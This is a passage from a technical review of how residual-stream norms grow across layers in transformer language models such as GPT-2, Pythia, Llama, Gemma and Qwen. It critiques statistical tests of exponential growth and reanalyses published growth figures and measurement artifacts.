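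This leaves the question of why the norm falls in some EleutherAI models and not, apparently, in GPT-2 or OPT. A footnote in the survey makes the contrast look stranger than it is. Citing the Pythia model card, it states that Pythia models have "exactly the same" architectures as their OPT counterparts. If that were true, the difference would have to come from training. But the match between the two families is one of size, and their layers work differently. Pythia and GPT-J, another EleutherAI model, run attention and the MLP in parallel, as Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, note in their description of the models. A parallel layer computes

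x_{l+1} = x_l + a(Norm(x_l)) + m(Norm(x_l))

where a and m are the attention and MLP sublayers. In the sequential layers of GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP can reinforce or offset what attention has just written. In Pythia, it can't react to attention's update until the next layer.

Pythia also encodes token positions by rotating vectors inside the attention sublayer, while OPT adds a position vector to the embedding, so OPT's curves start from a vector that includes position and Pythia's do not. The commenter on the survey suspected another difference, in how the models convert between tokens and vectors. Pythia has its own tokenizer, and its norm falls in the last layers, where the model also prepares its output scores. But the commenter would have expected this difference to cause irregularities in the first layer too, and the plots barely show any. GPT-Neo shares GPT-2's tokenizer and runs its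 sublayers in sequence, so neither the tokenizer nor the parallel layout could explain a fall in a GPT-Neo model.

The parallel layout doesn't prevent growth in the middle of the network. Kumar and colleagues measured the stream at five layers, always at the final token of the prompt, while the models solved two-digit addition and multiplication problems. The mean norm grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J between layers 4 and 24 of 28, and by a factor of 3.7 in Pythia 6.9B between layers 4 and 28 of 32. The average growth factors per layer were about 1.058 and 1.056, not far above the rate in GPT2-XL. Five points from a single token position are too few to determine the shape of the curve, and the measurements stop before the final layers, so they don't show whether the norm falls there.

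Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) followed up the survey in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, using six Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They averaged the norm over 10 million tokens, far more text than the survey used. They report that the mean norm increases across layers and don't mention a fall. For the last layer, they used the output before the final normalization, which could otherwise have produced an artificial drop at the end of their curves. They measured the norm to decide whether to correct for its changes when comparing the directions of neighboring layers' streams, and a rise of any shape was enough for that purpose. They plotted the norms on a linear axis and fitted no growth law, so their results support the survey's finding that the norm grows in Pythia but don't show whether it grows exponentially.

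## Statistical tests of exponential growth

A norm that grows more slowly than exponentially can still look like a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so growth factors from individual layers give a more sensitive test.

### Three curves with the same endpoints

If the norm rises from 100 to 488 over 36 layers, which is the GPT2-XL rate, the three curves that theory allows (exponential, linear and square-root) can all pass through both endpoints. At each layer, the exponential curve multiplies the norm by 1.045, the linear curve adds 10.8 to the norm, and the square-root curve adds about 6,337 to the squared norm.

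| | Exponential | Linear | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Norm after 9 layers | 149 | 197 | 259 |
| Norm after 18 layers | 221 | 294 | 352 |
| Norm after 27 layers | 328 | 391 | 426 |
| Norm after 36 layers | 488 | 488 | 488 |
| Growth factor, first layer | 1.045 | 1.108 | 1.278 |
| Growth factor, 18th layer | 1.045 | 1.038 | 1.027 |
| Growth factor, last layer | 1.045 | 1.023 | 1.014 |

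The norms differ considerably in the middle layers, but a logarithmic axis compresses the difference. If the plot also shows a first token with a norm in the thousands, the axis may have to run from 10 to 10,000. On a plot 10 cm tall, the linear curve would then rise at most 4 mm above the exponential one, and the square-root curve at most 8 mm. With a dozen tokens scattered around each curve, a reader could easily see all three as straight lines.

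The growth factors are much easier to tell apart, at least near the start. At the first layer, the linear curve grows more than twice as fast as the exponential, and the square-root curve six times as fast. By the 18th layer, the three factors are within 2% of each other. The early layers of a range therefore provide most of the evidence about the growth law. However, the norm grows unusually fast in the first layers of GPT2-XL anyway, and excluding those layers also removes some of this evidence.

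A simple test for exponential growth is to fit a line to log growth α against layer number. The slope should be zero if growth is exponential. For the linear law in the example, α falls from 0.102 to 0.022, and the fitted slope is about −0.0019 per layer. If individual layers deviate from the trend independently, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of the slope is about 0.0003. The linear law's slope is then nearly six standard errors from zero, so 36 layers are enough to distinguish it from a constant rate. But the test can't show that the rate is exactly constant, because a growth factor that drifted from 1.05 to 1.04 would have a slope of about −0.0003, which is within one standard error of zero.

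Liu and colleagues support their claim of exponential growth with a plot and one numerical example, in which the mean norm in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. These two values give an average growth factor of 1.16 per layer, but they fit linear growth equally well, in which case the factor would fall from 4.25 to 1.03 across the layers. The example must also misstate either the model or the layer number, because Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers.

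### Expodistance

Aubry and colleagues turn the condition of a constant growth factor into a single number, the expodistance:

ED = Var(α) / (mean α)²

The variance and mean are both taken across layers for a single token. Dividing by the squared mean removes the effect of the overall rate, so doubling every α leaves ED unchanged.

Two invented four-layer models illustrate ED. In model A, the values of α are 0.04, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.045 and a variance of 0.000025, so ED is 0.012. In model B, the values are 0.12, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The mean is again 0.045, and the norm grows by the same 20% in total, but the variance is 0.001925, so ED is 0.95.

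Aubry and colleagues call ED a coefficient of variation, a term that normally means the standard deviation divided by the mean. Their formula gives the square of that ratio, which makes modest variation look very small. For instance, an ED of 0.04 means the standard deviation of α is 20% of its mean.

It is also hard to judge a value of ED without knowing what the rival laws would give. In the 36-layer example, ED is 0 for the exponential curve, 0.23 for the linear one and 1.15 for the square root. These reference values depend on how far the norm rises. For a linear curve that rises by a total factor R in many small steps,

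ED ≈ (R − 1)² / (R (ln R)²) − 1

If the norm only doubles, the formula gives 0.04 for linear growth. Replacing R with R² gives the value for square-root growth, which is 0.17 for a doubling. Almost any smooth curve therefore has a low expodistance when the total growth is small. To rule out linear growth, a researcher has to compare the measured expodistance with the value for a linear curve with the same endpoints. That value will differ from model to model.

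ED also does not depend on the order of the layers. The 36 growth rates of the linear curve fall steadily with depth and give an ED of 0.23. If they were shuffled, they would look like noise around a constant rate, but ED would still be 0.23. Only the steady fall is evidence for linear growth, and a plot of α against layer number would show it.

ED can also be low when the growth rate changes suddenly. If α is 0.06 in the first half of a network and 0.03 in the second half, ED is only 0.11. There is some reason to expect such changes. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, layer updates become much smaller relative to the stream near the middle of the network and stay small until the last few layers. The growth rate would stay constant only if the updates also aligned more closely with the stream at that depth, by just enough to offset their smaller size.

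### Results in trained models

The study by Aubry and colleagues covers 38 open models, 24 base and 14 fine-tuned, ranging from GPT-2 small to the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The selection is much wider than in the 2023 survey and includes RMSNorm models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. The fine-tuned models add less evidence than 14 independent models would, because most of them start from the weights of a base model and probably inherit its growth curve.

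The prompts were 1,200 questions from six benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and Winogrande. For each trained model, Aubry and colleagues plotted the median expodistance over the prompts, with a bar showing the interquartile range (the middle half of the values). For the randomly initialized models, they tested the spacing of the steps instead.

They conclude that growth is exponential in all the models they considered, with "consistently low values" of ED that depend little on the number of parameters. They plot these values on a logarithmic axis but don't list them, and they don't name any model as a poor fit or give a reference value for linear or square-root growth. The result shows that growth is fairly regular in the trained models. It favors an exponential over a linear curve only if ED is well below the value linear growth would give, which might be 0.04 in one model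 and 0.4 in another (the norm would have to grow nearly eightfold for the latter).

Aubry and colleagues cite the short interquartile bars as a sign that the property is robust, and the bars do show that a model's ED hardly varies across prompts. They do not show that the growth is exponential, because a model whose norm grew exactly linearly for every prompt would have equally short bars. Using more prompts reduces the error in each layer's growth rate, but testing the growth law requires comparing layers, of which there are at most 80.

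Some of their other plots suggest that a single rate doesn't describe the whole network. They measured the norm and several other properties of the stream at each depth, using 100 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-2. In most of these plots, they mark a depth at which the behavior changes drastically. In two-dimensional projections of the stream's path, they describe the norm as increasing in the second half of the layers, with a possible abrupt change in the last one. This is compatible with exponential growth over part of the network, but it conflicts with growth at one exponential rate from the embedding to the output, which an expodistance of zero over all layers would imply.

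### Outliers and small growth rates

Expodistance (ED) can be misleadingly high because it divides by the squared mean of α. Suppose the values of α in a four-layer model are 0.03, −0.02, 0.03 and −0.03. No layer changes the norm by more than about 3%, but the mean is only 0.0025, so ED is 123. If the norm doesn't change at all, ED is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. A high ED may therefore mean that the norm barely grows, so readers also need the mean of α to interpret it.

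The other weakness is that a single layer can dominate the result. If 35 layers have α of exactly 0.044 and the first layer has α of 0.5, which is a growth factor of 1.65, ED rises from 0 to 1.7, higher than for the square-root curve. A model can thus fail the test because of its first layer even if the norm grows exponentially over a long stretch of later layers.

The last layer is a particular risk because, in the notation of Aubry and colleagues, its output already includes the final normalization. If they computed α from such outputs in a model of width 1,600 with final gains of 1, a stream that had reached a norm of 488 would drop to 40, and the last α would be ln(40/488), or about −2.5. With 35 regular layers before it, ED would be around 250. An artifact this large is hard to reconcile with the low values they describe. But final gains are often far from 1, and a smaller artifact would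 be hard to notice in the plot.

For some of their measurements on Pythia, Aubry and colleagues compute ED over a sliding window of 11 layers, so that an unusual first or last layer affects only the windows near it. But the norm doesn't grow much over 11 layers. In the middle of the 36-layer example, the linear curve rises by a factor of about 1.5 over such a window, and its ED is only 0.014, compared with 0.027 for the square-root curve. Windows short enough to avoid the ends therefore can't distinguish the growth laws unless the individual layers are extremely regular.

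### The eigenvalue test

Dhor and Chen (2026) address norm growth in *Intrinsic Structure*, which is mainly about whether the structures that interpretability methods find belong to the model or to the method. They treat depth as time and look for a linear rule that predicts the state after a layer from the state before it.

A transformer layer isn't linear, so they don't apply the rule to the stream alone. They choose a list of functions of the stream, called observables, and collect their values in a vector Ψ(x). Least squares then gives the matrices A and B for which

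Ψ(x_{l+1}) ≈ A Ψ(x_l) + B u_l

holds as closely as possible, where u_l is the attention update. This is a finite approximation to the Koopman operator, a mathematical tool that replaces a nonlinear process with a linear one acting on functions of the state. Their standard list combines two kinds of observable: projections of the stream onto the directions in which it varies most, and wave-like functions of random projections. The data are streams from WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of each model's depth.

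The eigenvalues of A describe how the observables would change if A were applied at layer after layer. For each real, positive eigenvalue λ, A multiplies some combination of the observables by λ at each step, so that combination grows if λ is above 1 and shrinks if λ is below 1. Dhor and Chen add ln ‖x‖ to the observables and compare the largest eigenvalue above 1 with the growth factor they measure directly. They also report the total growth of the norm over the layers they analyze.

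| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Measured growth factor per layer | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 | 4.3-fold |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 | 1.5-fold |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 | 4.4-fold |

Dhor and Chen note that the eigenvalues agree with the measured growth factors to within a few percent, and that the method doesn't force this agreement. But a small percentage difference between factors close to 1 can be a large difference in growth rate. The logarithm of the eigenvalue is 22% higher than that of the measured factor in GPT-2 small, 37% higher in Gemma and 9% lower in Qwen. Over Gemma's 26 layers, the eigenvalue of 1.107 would give 14-fold growth, and the measured factor of 1.077 would give 6.9-fold growth. The comparison covers only three models, and the eigenvalues have no error bars.

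Even perfect agreement would only support the size of the growth rate, not show that the rate is constant. A matrix has fixed eigenvalues whatever data it is fitted to, so the fitted rule grows exponentially even when the norm doesn't. For example, on the linear curve from 100 to 488, the single multiplier that best predicts each norm from the previous one, by least squares, is 1.032, and the average growth factor is 1.045. These agree to within about 1%, more closely than in any of the three models, even though the curve's growth is exactly linear.

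Dhor and Chen fit a separate matrix at each depth, so their eigenvalue need not be an average over layers. But a fit at one depth does not measure the growth rate at another. Testing whether the rate is constant would require comparing the norm's eigenvalue at several depths in the same model, and Dhor and Chen give only one value per model.

Based on the paper's own numbers, the growth rate seems to vary across layers. At a constant factor of 1.326 per layer, Qwen would reach 4.4-fold growth in about five layers, but the span from one quarter to three quarters of its depth contains 18. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, 4.3-fold growth at 1.111 per layer would take about 14 layers, and the model has only 12. The paper doesn't state at which layers the per-layer factors apply or how they average over tokens. If the factors come from a single depth, the totals show that the norm grows at quite different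 rates in other layers. If they are averages of the tokens' growth factors, a few tokens with very large jumps could have raised them.

In another experiment, they fitted one matrix to all depths together, and it predicted new data less accurately than separate matrices did. The relative error rose from 0.263 to 0.433 in GPT-2 small, from 0.326 to 0.417 in Gemma and from 0.244 to 0.291 in Qwen. The eigenvalues at neighboring depths also differed by several times the sampling error. The best linear rule therefore changes with depth. However, these results concern all the observables at once, so the norm could still grow at a steady rate while the stream's direction followed different rules in different layers.

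The eigenvalue also does not match the observable, which is the log norm. When the norm grows by a factor g, its logarithm increases by ln g, and adding a constant corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1, not g. For example, if two streams with norms of 100 and 200 each grow by 10%, their log norms both increase by 0.095 and stay the same distance apart. A multiplier above 1 for the log norm would mean faster than exponential growth.

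An eigenvalue close to the measured growth factor g could come from the other observables. If the stream grows by a factor of g without changing direction, so does its projection onto any fixed direction, and Dhor and Chen's observables already included such projections. Their comparison lacks the obvious control, which is the largest eigenvalue before they added ln ‖x‖. If that eigenvalue was already close to g, the log norm contributed little to the match.

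### What a sufficient test needs

Neither expodistance nor the eigenvalue test involves fitting a slower growth law to the same norms. A better test would start with a range of layers the researcher states in advance, such as all but the first and last 10%. If the right range is unclear, the researcher can fit several ranges and report how much the growth rate changes. The norm also has to grow enough over the range to distinguish exponential growth from slower growth.

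Exponential, linear and square-root growth are easy to fit because each is a straight line in some function of the norm. If N is the norm and l is the layer, exponential growth is ln N = a + bl, linear growth is N = a + bl and square-root growth is N² = a + bl. Each has two free parameters, so none can fit better merely because it has more of them. The errors of all three fits should be measured in ln N. Otherwise the layers with the largest norms would count most, and the comparison would mix different units.

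The square-root, linear and exponential laws can be combined into a single family, N^k = a + bl, where k = 2 gives the square-root law, k = 1 gives the linear law, and the curve approaches an exponential as k approaches 0. Negative values of k describe faster-than-exponential growth, which the 2023 survey found in GPT-2 small. An estimate of k with an error range would show how close a model is to exponential growth, and would be easier to compare across models than expodistance.

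A summary statistic isn't enough without the residuals, which are the differences between the measured and fitted values of ln N at each layer. If growth is exponential, the residuals should scatter around zero with no pattern. If growth is linear, an exponential fit leaves positive residuals in the middle layers and negative ones at both ends. Faster-than-exponential growth leaves the opposite pattern, and a sudden change in growth rate would appear as a kink. Since neighboring layers may deviate together, a long run of residuals with the same sign is more informative than the average size of the residuals.

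Prediction is a harder test than fitting. The researcher can fit each law to the first half of the declared range and use it to predict the norm at the end. In the 36-layer example, suppose the norm follows the exponential curve and has risen from 100 to 221 by layer 18. The three fits agree exactly at layer 18, but at layer 36 the exponential predicts 488, the line 342 and the square root 296. The slower laws fall short by 30% and 39%, errors that are easy to see even on a logarithmic plot.

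## Later measurements: model families, sizes and growth rates

Since the 2023 survey, researchers have measured the residual norm in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, usually as a side result. Most report only the total growth between two layers. An average growth factor calculated from that total can't show whether the growth is exponential, but it can be used to compare models.

### Published growth figures

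A dagger in the table marks a value calculated from published numbers. The factor per layer is the nth root of the total growth, where n is the number of layers between the two measurements.

| Model | Layers | Range measured | Total growth | Growth factor per layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | after layer 0 to after layer 11 | 8† | 1.21† | 2023 survey |
| GPT2-XL | 48 | layers 5 to 41 | 4.9† | 1.045 | 2023 survey |
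| GPT2-XL | 48 | all layers | about 7† | 1.04† | 2023 survey |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | layers 4 to 24 | 3.1 | 1.058† | Kumar and colleagues |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layers 4 to 28 | 3.7 | 1.056† | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | layers 4 to 28 | 8.8 | 1.095† | Kumar and colleagues |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | middle half, or all layers | 4.3 | 1.28† or 1.13† | Dhor and Chen |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | middle half, or all layers | 1.5 | 1.032† or 1.016† | Dhor and Chen |
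| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | middle half, or all layers | 4.4 | 1.086† or 1.042† | Dhor and Chen |
| Llama 3.2 1B (as labeled) | 16 | "layer 0" to "layer 31" | 102† | 1.36† over 15 layers, 1.16† over 31 | Liu and colleagues |

Dhor and Chen give each total for "the analysed range" of the model. This probably means the middle half of the network, where they took their data, but it could mean the whole network, so the table shows the factor for both readings.

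Neither reading matches the per-layer factors in their eigenvalue comparison. The table uses the totals because they give rates closer to those of other models, but the Gemma and Qwen rates are rough.

Two measurements of total norm growth in GPT-2 small disagree. At the survey's average rate, the norm would grow 3.1-fold over the middle six layers and about 8-fold over the whole network. Dhor and Chen's figure of 4.3 falls between these totals and matches neither. The two measurements used different text (Wikipedia articles in one, strings written by GPT-4 in the other). The survey also excluded the first position, which Dhor and Chen may not have done.

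Including the first position could lower the total growth. If one token in each of Dhor and Chen's 128-token sequences kept a norm of 3,000 while the others grew from 55 to 440, as in the survey, the mean norm would grow 5.9-fold instead of 8-fold. Whatever the cause, two measurements of the same model differ by nearly a factor of two in total growth, so differences of that size between models in separate papers may come from the measurement method.

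The row for Llama 3.2 1B is the least reliable, because either the model or the layer number must be wrong. If the model is right and the second norm comes from its last layer, the average factor is 1.36, the highest in the table. If the layer number is right, the factor is 1.16 and the model must be a different one, possibly Llama 2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, which both have 32 layers and were also used in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

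The Llama 3.1 8B row allows a partial check of the 102-fold figure. If the norm grows 8.8-fold between layers 4 and 28, a 102-fold total requires another 11.6-fold growth over the remaining seven layers, or about 1.42-fold per layer. This is conceivable, because the norm often changes fastest near the ends of a network, but it doesn't show which model was measured. The 102-fold figure can't be used to compare growth rates until someone repeats the measurement.

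### Models of the same size from different families

Kumar and colleagues measured three models with a width of 4,096, using the same prompts, token position and relative depths, which allows the cleanest comparison between families. Two of them, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, also have the same number of layers, and their parameter counts differ by less than 20%. Over the same 24 layers, the norm grows 3.7-fold in Pythia and 8.8-fold in Llama, a log growth of 0.055 and 0.091 per layer respectively.

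Size can't explain much of this gap, but other differences between the models could. Llama uses RMSNorm and runs its sublayers in sequence, while Pythia uses LayerNorm and runs them in parallel. Llama also has a different tokenizer, and Meta trained it on far more text. GPT-J shares Pythia's developer, LayerNorm and parallel layout, and its growth factor is almost the same (1.058 against Pythia's 1.056). This fits the idea that the norm grows at similar rates in models with similar design and training, but three models are too few to tell which of the shared features matters.

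The growth factor also depends on the initial norm. Kumar and colleagues report that at every layer they measured, the mean norm in GPT-J and Pythia is between 4.8 and 20.1 times as large as in Llama. Since Llama's norm grows by a larger factor, this ratio must shrink with depth. Pythia's norm must be at least 11 times Llama's at layer 4 to still be at least 4.8 times Llama's at layer 28. In absolute terms, Pythia's norm therefore rises by at least about four times as much as Llama's, even though its growth factor is lower.

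Since normalization removes the stream's scale, a model could reach similar predictions whether its stream and updates are both small or both large. Total growth will be high if the later updates are large relative to the early stream. Llama's 8.8-fold growth may therefore reflect small vectors at layer 4 as much as large updates afterward.

Gemma-2-2B is the clearest outlier, with total growth of only 1.5-fold. Dhor and Chen describe Gemma 2 as a pre-norm model with RMSNorm, but it also normalizes each sublayer's output, as in Peri-LN, which limits the size of the updates. It also multiplies its token embeddings by √D, which is 48 in this model, so the stream's initial norm is larger than it would otherwise be. Both features could reduce the growth factor, so Gemma's low figure is weak evidence about ordinary pre-norm models. It also can't be used to distinguish exponential from linear growth,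 because an exponential and a straight line that both rise 1.5-fold differ by at most 2%.

Llama 3.1 8B would be a much better test. An exponential that rises 8.8-fold between layers 4 and 28 reaches 3.0 times its initial value at layer 16, while a straight line with the same endpoints reaches 4.9 times. Layer 16 is one of the five layers that Kumar and colleagues read, so the mean norm there would distinguish the two curves.

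### Norms and angles in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured several sizes of Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT on much more text. They mainly studied how a language model's loss depends on its number of layers. To see what the layers do, they ran each model on 4,800 documents from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, keeping up to 1,024 tokens of each, for a total of about 2 million. For every token, they recorded the norm of the residual stream at each layer boundary and the angle between the stream before and after each layer.

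They describe the norms only in words, saying that the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the middle layers do not change it much. This is compatible with growth of a few percent per layer. A 5% change is small next to the changes in the first and last layers, but it compounds to 2.9-fold over the 22 middle layers of Pythia 410M, the model they discuss most. A constant norm would fit the description just as well, but the measurements of Pythia by Kumar and colleagues and by Lawson and colleagues favor growth.

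The norm at the last boundary needs some caution because the hidden states came from the Hugging Face software library, which normally applies the final normalization before returning the last one. The middle layers aren't affected.

The angles are more informative, because they limit how the norm can grow. Let φ be the angle by which a layer turns the stream, and let p be the part of the layer's update that lies along the stream, as a fraction of the stream's norm. If the update points partly against the stream, p is negative. After the update, the new stream extends a distance of (1 + p)‖x‖ along the old direction. This distance also equals the new norm times cos φ, so the growth factor is

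g = (1 + p) / cos φ

The turn by itself lengthens the stream, and the part of the update along the stream adds to this or offsets it. For Pythia 410M, *Inverse Depth Scaling* uses a turn of 0.45 radians (about 26 degrees) per middle layer to represent the typical token. If the updates were at right angles to the stream, p would be zero and the norm would grow by 11% per layer. Growth of 4.5% requires p to be about −0.06, and no growth requires −0.10. *Inverse Depth Scaling* describes the change in norm as small, so the middle layers of this model probably write updates that point slightly against the stream and remove some of what it contains. This inference assumes that most tokens turn by close to the typical angle.

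The angles are also evidence about the growth law. For 99.6% of tokens in Pythia 410M, the middle layers all turn the stream by a similar amount. The remaining 0.4% barely turn after the early layers and seem to be mostly the first tokens of documents. Under the square-root law, updates of constant size are at right angles to a stream that keeps getting longer, so each layer should turn the stream less than the one before. For a stream that starts near zero, the angle would shrink roughly threefold between layers 2 and 23. If the norm grew linearly from aligned updates, the stream would not turn.

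If the norm rises while the angle stays the same, the sideways part of the updates must grow in proportion to the stream. This is one of two conditions for exponential growth. The other is that p stays the same from layer to layer, which can't be determined from the angles. For example, if p changed from about −0.046 to −0.073, the growth factor would fall from 1.06 to 1.03, but every layer would still turn the stream by 26 degrees. The even angles are therefore evidence against updates of constant size at right angles to the stream, but they don't establish a constant growth rate.

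The result may not extend to all large models, since Csordás and colleagues found that relative update size falls halfway through Llama 3.1 70B. *Inverse Depth Scaling* itself notes that OPT behaves somewhat differently from Pythia and Qwen2.5, because its last few layers, not just the last one, seem to perform a separate operation.

### Depth, width and number of parameters

The residual stream norm grows more slowly per layer in GPT2-XL than in GPT-2 small, but GPT2-XL has four times as many layers, and the total growth is similar, at about 7-fold and 8-fold respectively. Deeper models might therefore spread the same total growth over more layers, which would make the log growth per layer inversely proportional to the number of layers. If so, the 8-fold growth in GPT-2 small implies an average growth factor of 1.044 per layer for a 48-layer model. The measured average for GPT2-XL is about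 1.04 over all layers and 1.045 over the middle ones.

The match is weaker than it looks because the GPT-2 small figure starts after the first layer, while the GPT2-XL total covers the whole network. Dhor and Chen's total for GPT-2 small is only 4.3. Besides being deeper, GPT2-XL is about twice as wide as GPT-2 small and has about 12 times as many parameters, and either difference could explain its lower rate.

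Ordinary model families make these effects hard to separate, because developers usually increase width and depth together. The layers of a transformer contain roughly 12 × width² × depth parameters, so fixing width and depth also fixes the parameter count. *Inverse Depth Scaling* finds that depth in DeepMind's Chinchilla models rises approximately as width to the power 0.67. In a family with that relationship, a model with ten times as many parameters would have about 1.8 times as many layers. If log growth per layer depended only on depth and was inversely proportional to it, the larger model would have a little over half the log growth per layer. A plot of growth rate against parameter count would then show a clear decline, even though neither width nor parameter count had any effect of its own.

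Comparing different model families gives little support for constant total growth. If the total were constant, a model's log growth per layer times its number of layers would be the same for every model. The table has five models with a clear range of layers.

| Model | Layers | Width | Log growth per layer | Log growth × layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2023 survey) | 12 | 768 | 0.189 | 2.3 |
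| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 4,096 | 0.057 | 1.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.055 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.091 | 2.9 |
| GPT2-XL (layers 5 to 41) | 48 | 1,600 | 0.044 | 2.1 |

Multiplying log growth per layer by the number of layers reduces the ratio of the highest value to the lowest from 4.3 to 1.8, but almost all of this reduction comes from GPT-2 small, the only shallow model. Among the other four models, the ratio falls only from 2.1 to 1.8. Pythia and Llama have the same depth, so no adjustment based on depth alone could remove the difference between them.

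Judging by the table, width is unlikely to be the main cause of the lower rate in GPT2-XL. If the norm grew more slowly per layer in wider models, the three models with a width of 4,096 should have lower rates than GPT2-XL, but all three have higher rates. A width effect could still exist within a single family, where the other differences are smaller.

*Inverse Depth Scaling* reports that, across the Pythia models, the average angle by which a middle layer turns the residual stream is approximately inversely proportional to the number of layers. This looks like direct support for a constant total. The angles at the first and last layers stay large whatever the depth.

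It does not follow that the growth in norm also spreads evenly over the layers. For small angles, 1/cos φ is about 1 + φ²/2, so halving the angle reduces the growth due to turning to a quarter. Twice as many layers then produce only half as much log growth in total. Suppose that every update is at a right angle to the stream and that the angle is 0.45 radians in a 24-layer model, 0.225 in a 48-layer model and 0.1125 in a 96-layer model. The norm would grow by these amounts:

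| Layers | Angle per layer (radians) | Growth factor per layer | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.45 | 1.111 | 12-fold |
| 48 | 0.225 | 1.026 | 3.4-fold |
| 96 | 0.1125 | 1.006 | 1.8-fold |

If turning were the only source of growth, the norm would grow much less overall in deeper models. For total growth to stay the same regardless of model depth, the part of the update along the stream would have to make up the difference. At a total of 7-fold, p would have to be about −0.023 in the 24-layer model and +0.015 in the 48-layer model, so the shallower model's layers would write slightly against the stream and the deeper model's layers slightly along it. The angle measurements are compatible with this but provide no evidence for it.

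Unlike the GPT-2 comparison, the angle result has been reproduced in a controlled experiment. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained small residual networks, with 6 to 48 layers and a width of 32, to imitate the outputs of a 128-layer "teacher" network. The small networks had MLP sublayers with RMSNorm but no attention. When each layer of the teacher had its own random weights, the trained networks turned the stream by a similar angle at every layer, and the average angle was again inversely proportional to depth. Depth alone can therefore produce this pattern, at least in a simplified model. The experiment concerned angles and loss, so it doesn't show how the growth rate of the norm depends on depth.

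None of the studies behind these figures fits the norm's growth rate against depth at fixed width, or against width at fixed depth. The Pythia models would allow both comparisons, since EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order. The 1B and 1.4B models both have a width of 2,048, with 16 and 24 layers respectively. If total growth doesn't depend on depth, and the rate in Pythia 6.9B is typical of the family, the norm should grow by about 11.5% per layer in the 1B model and 7.5% in the 1.4B model. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, so depth could not explain any difference between their growth rates.

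## The first layers, the last layers and the first token

Published growth rates usually describe the middle of a network, because the norm behaves differently in the first and last layers. Depending on the software, the last point of a measured curve may not be a norm of the residual stream. The first token's norm also changes across layers differently from those of other tokens, and it can dominate the average over a short prompt.

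### Fast growth in the first layers

The 2023 survey's plot for GPT2-XL shows that the growth factor of ordinary tokens starts high and soon settles, but the survey gives no numbers for individual layers, and its published norms are too rough to calculate them from. The norm rises about 7-fold overall and 4.9-fold between layers 5 and 41, which leaves a factor of about 1.4 for the 12 layers outside that range. Growth of 4.5% per layer would give 1.7. This difference is too small to show that the norm grows more slowly at the ends than in the middle, because 7-fold is a rounded figure and a final norm of 250 instead of 200 would close the gap. The starting norm of about 30 comes from a plot that begins after the first attention update, so it isn't the norm of the embedding.

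We would expect fast early growth if the embedding is short. The first sublayer's input is normalized to length √D, so a short embedding doesn't make the first update small. If the embedding has norm 5 and each layer adds an update of norm 10 at a right angle to the stream, the norm goes from 5 to 11.2, 15, 18 and 20.6 over four layers, and the growth factor per layer falls from 2.24 to 1.14.

The growth can still become exponential later. If the updates are at right angles to the stream, start at length u and grow by a factor g per layer, the squared norm after l layers is

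‖x_l‖² = ‖x_0‖² + u² (g^{2l} − 1) / (g² − 1)

The growth factor of the norm then approaches g whatever the norm of the embedding. It equals g from the first layer only if the embedding has norm u / √(g² − 1), which is 3.3u for g = 1.045. If the embedding's norm is smaller than this, the growth factor starts above g, and if it is larger, the factor starts below g.

However, the growth factor would approach g gradually. If the embedding were as long as the first update, the factor would be 1.41 at the first layer, 1.11 at the sixth and 1.07 at the eleventh. GPT2-XL's growth factor settles by layer 5, so a short embedding is probably not the whole reason for its fast start. The first updates must also be longer than the later trend implies. The survey's plot of MLP updates supports this, because their size divided by 1.045^N drops at first and then stays roughly constant.

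In *Inverse Depth Scaling*, Liu and colleagues found that the first layer of Pythia 410M turns the residual stream by close to 90 degrees, compared with about 26 degrees for a typical middle layer. To turn a vector by an angle φ of up to 90 degrees, an update must be at least sin φ times as long as the vector, so the first layer's update is at least about as long as the embedding. The angle alone doesn't determine how much the norm grows. A turn of 80 degrees would require 5.8-fold growth if the update were at a right angle to the embedding, but the norm might hardly grow if the update cancelled most of the embedding.

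The large first-layer angle is similar in Pythia models of different depths. If the fast start takes about the same number of layers in every model, researchers should leave out a fixed number of layers from their fits rather than a fixed percentage. Leaving out the first 10% removes about five layers from GPT2-XL but only one from GPT-2 small. In Aubry and colleagues' Pythia measurements, the norm late in training appears to grow exponentially, particularly from layer 5 to layer 20.

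### Final normalization and the last point of the curve

The Hugging Face library normally returns the last hidden state after the final normalization, whereas TransformerLens can record the stream as it leaves the last layer. If all the final gains are 1, the last state from Hugging Face has norm √D for every token. A stream that had reached a norm of 200 in GPT2-XL would then appear to fall to 40, and one that had reached about 440 in GPT-2 small would appear to fall to 28.

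The size and direction of this artifact depend on the gains. If every gain in GPT2-XL were 5, the last point would be 200 and the curve would look normal. If every gain were 10, the norm would seem to double in the last layer. A better sign of the artifact is that tokens with very different norms suddenly have similar ones. Researchers can also check directly by multiplying the last state by the model's output matrix and adding the output bias, if there is one. If this reproduces the output scores, and the model doesn't rescale them afterward, the state has already passed through the final normalization.

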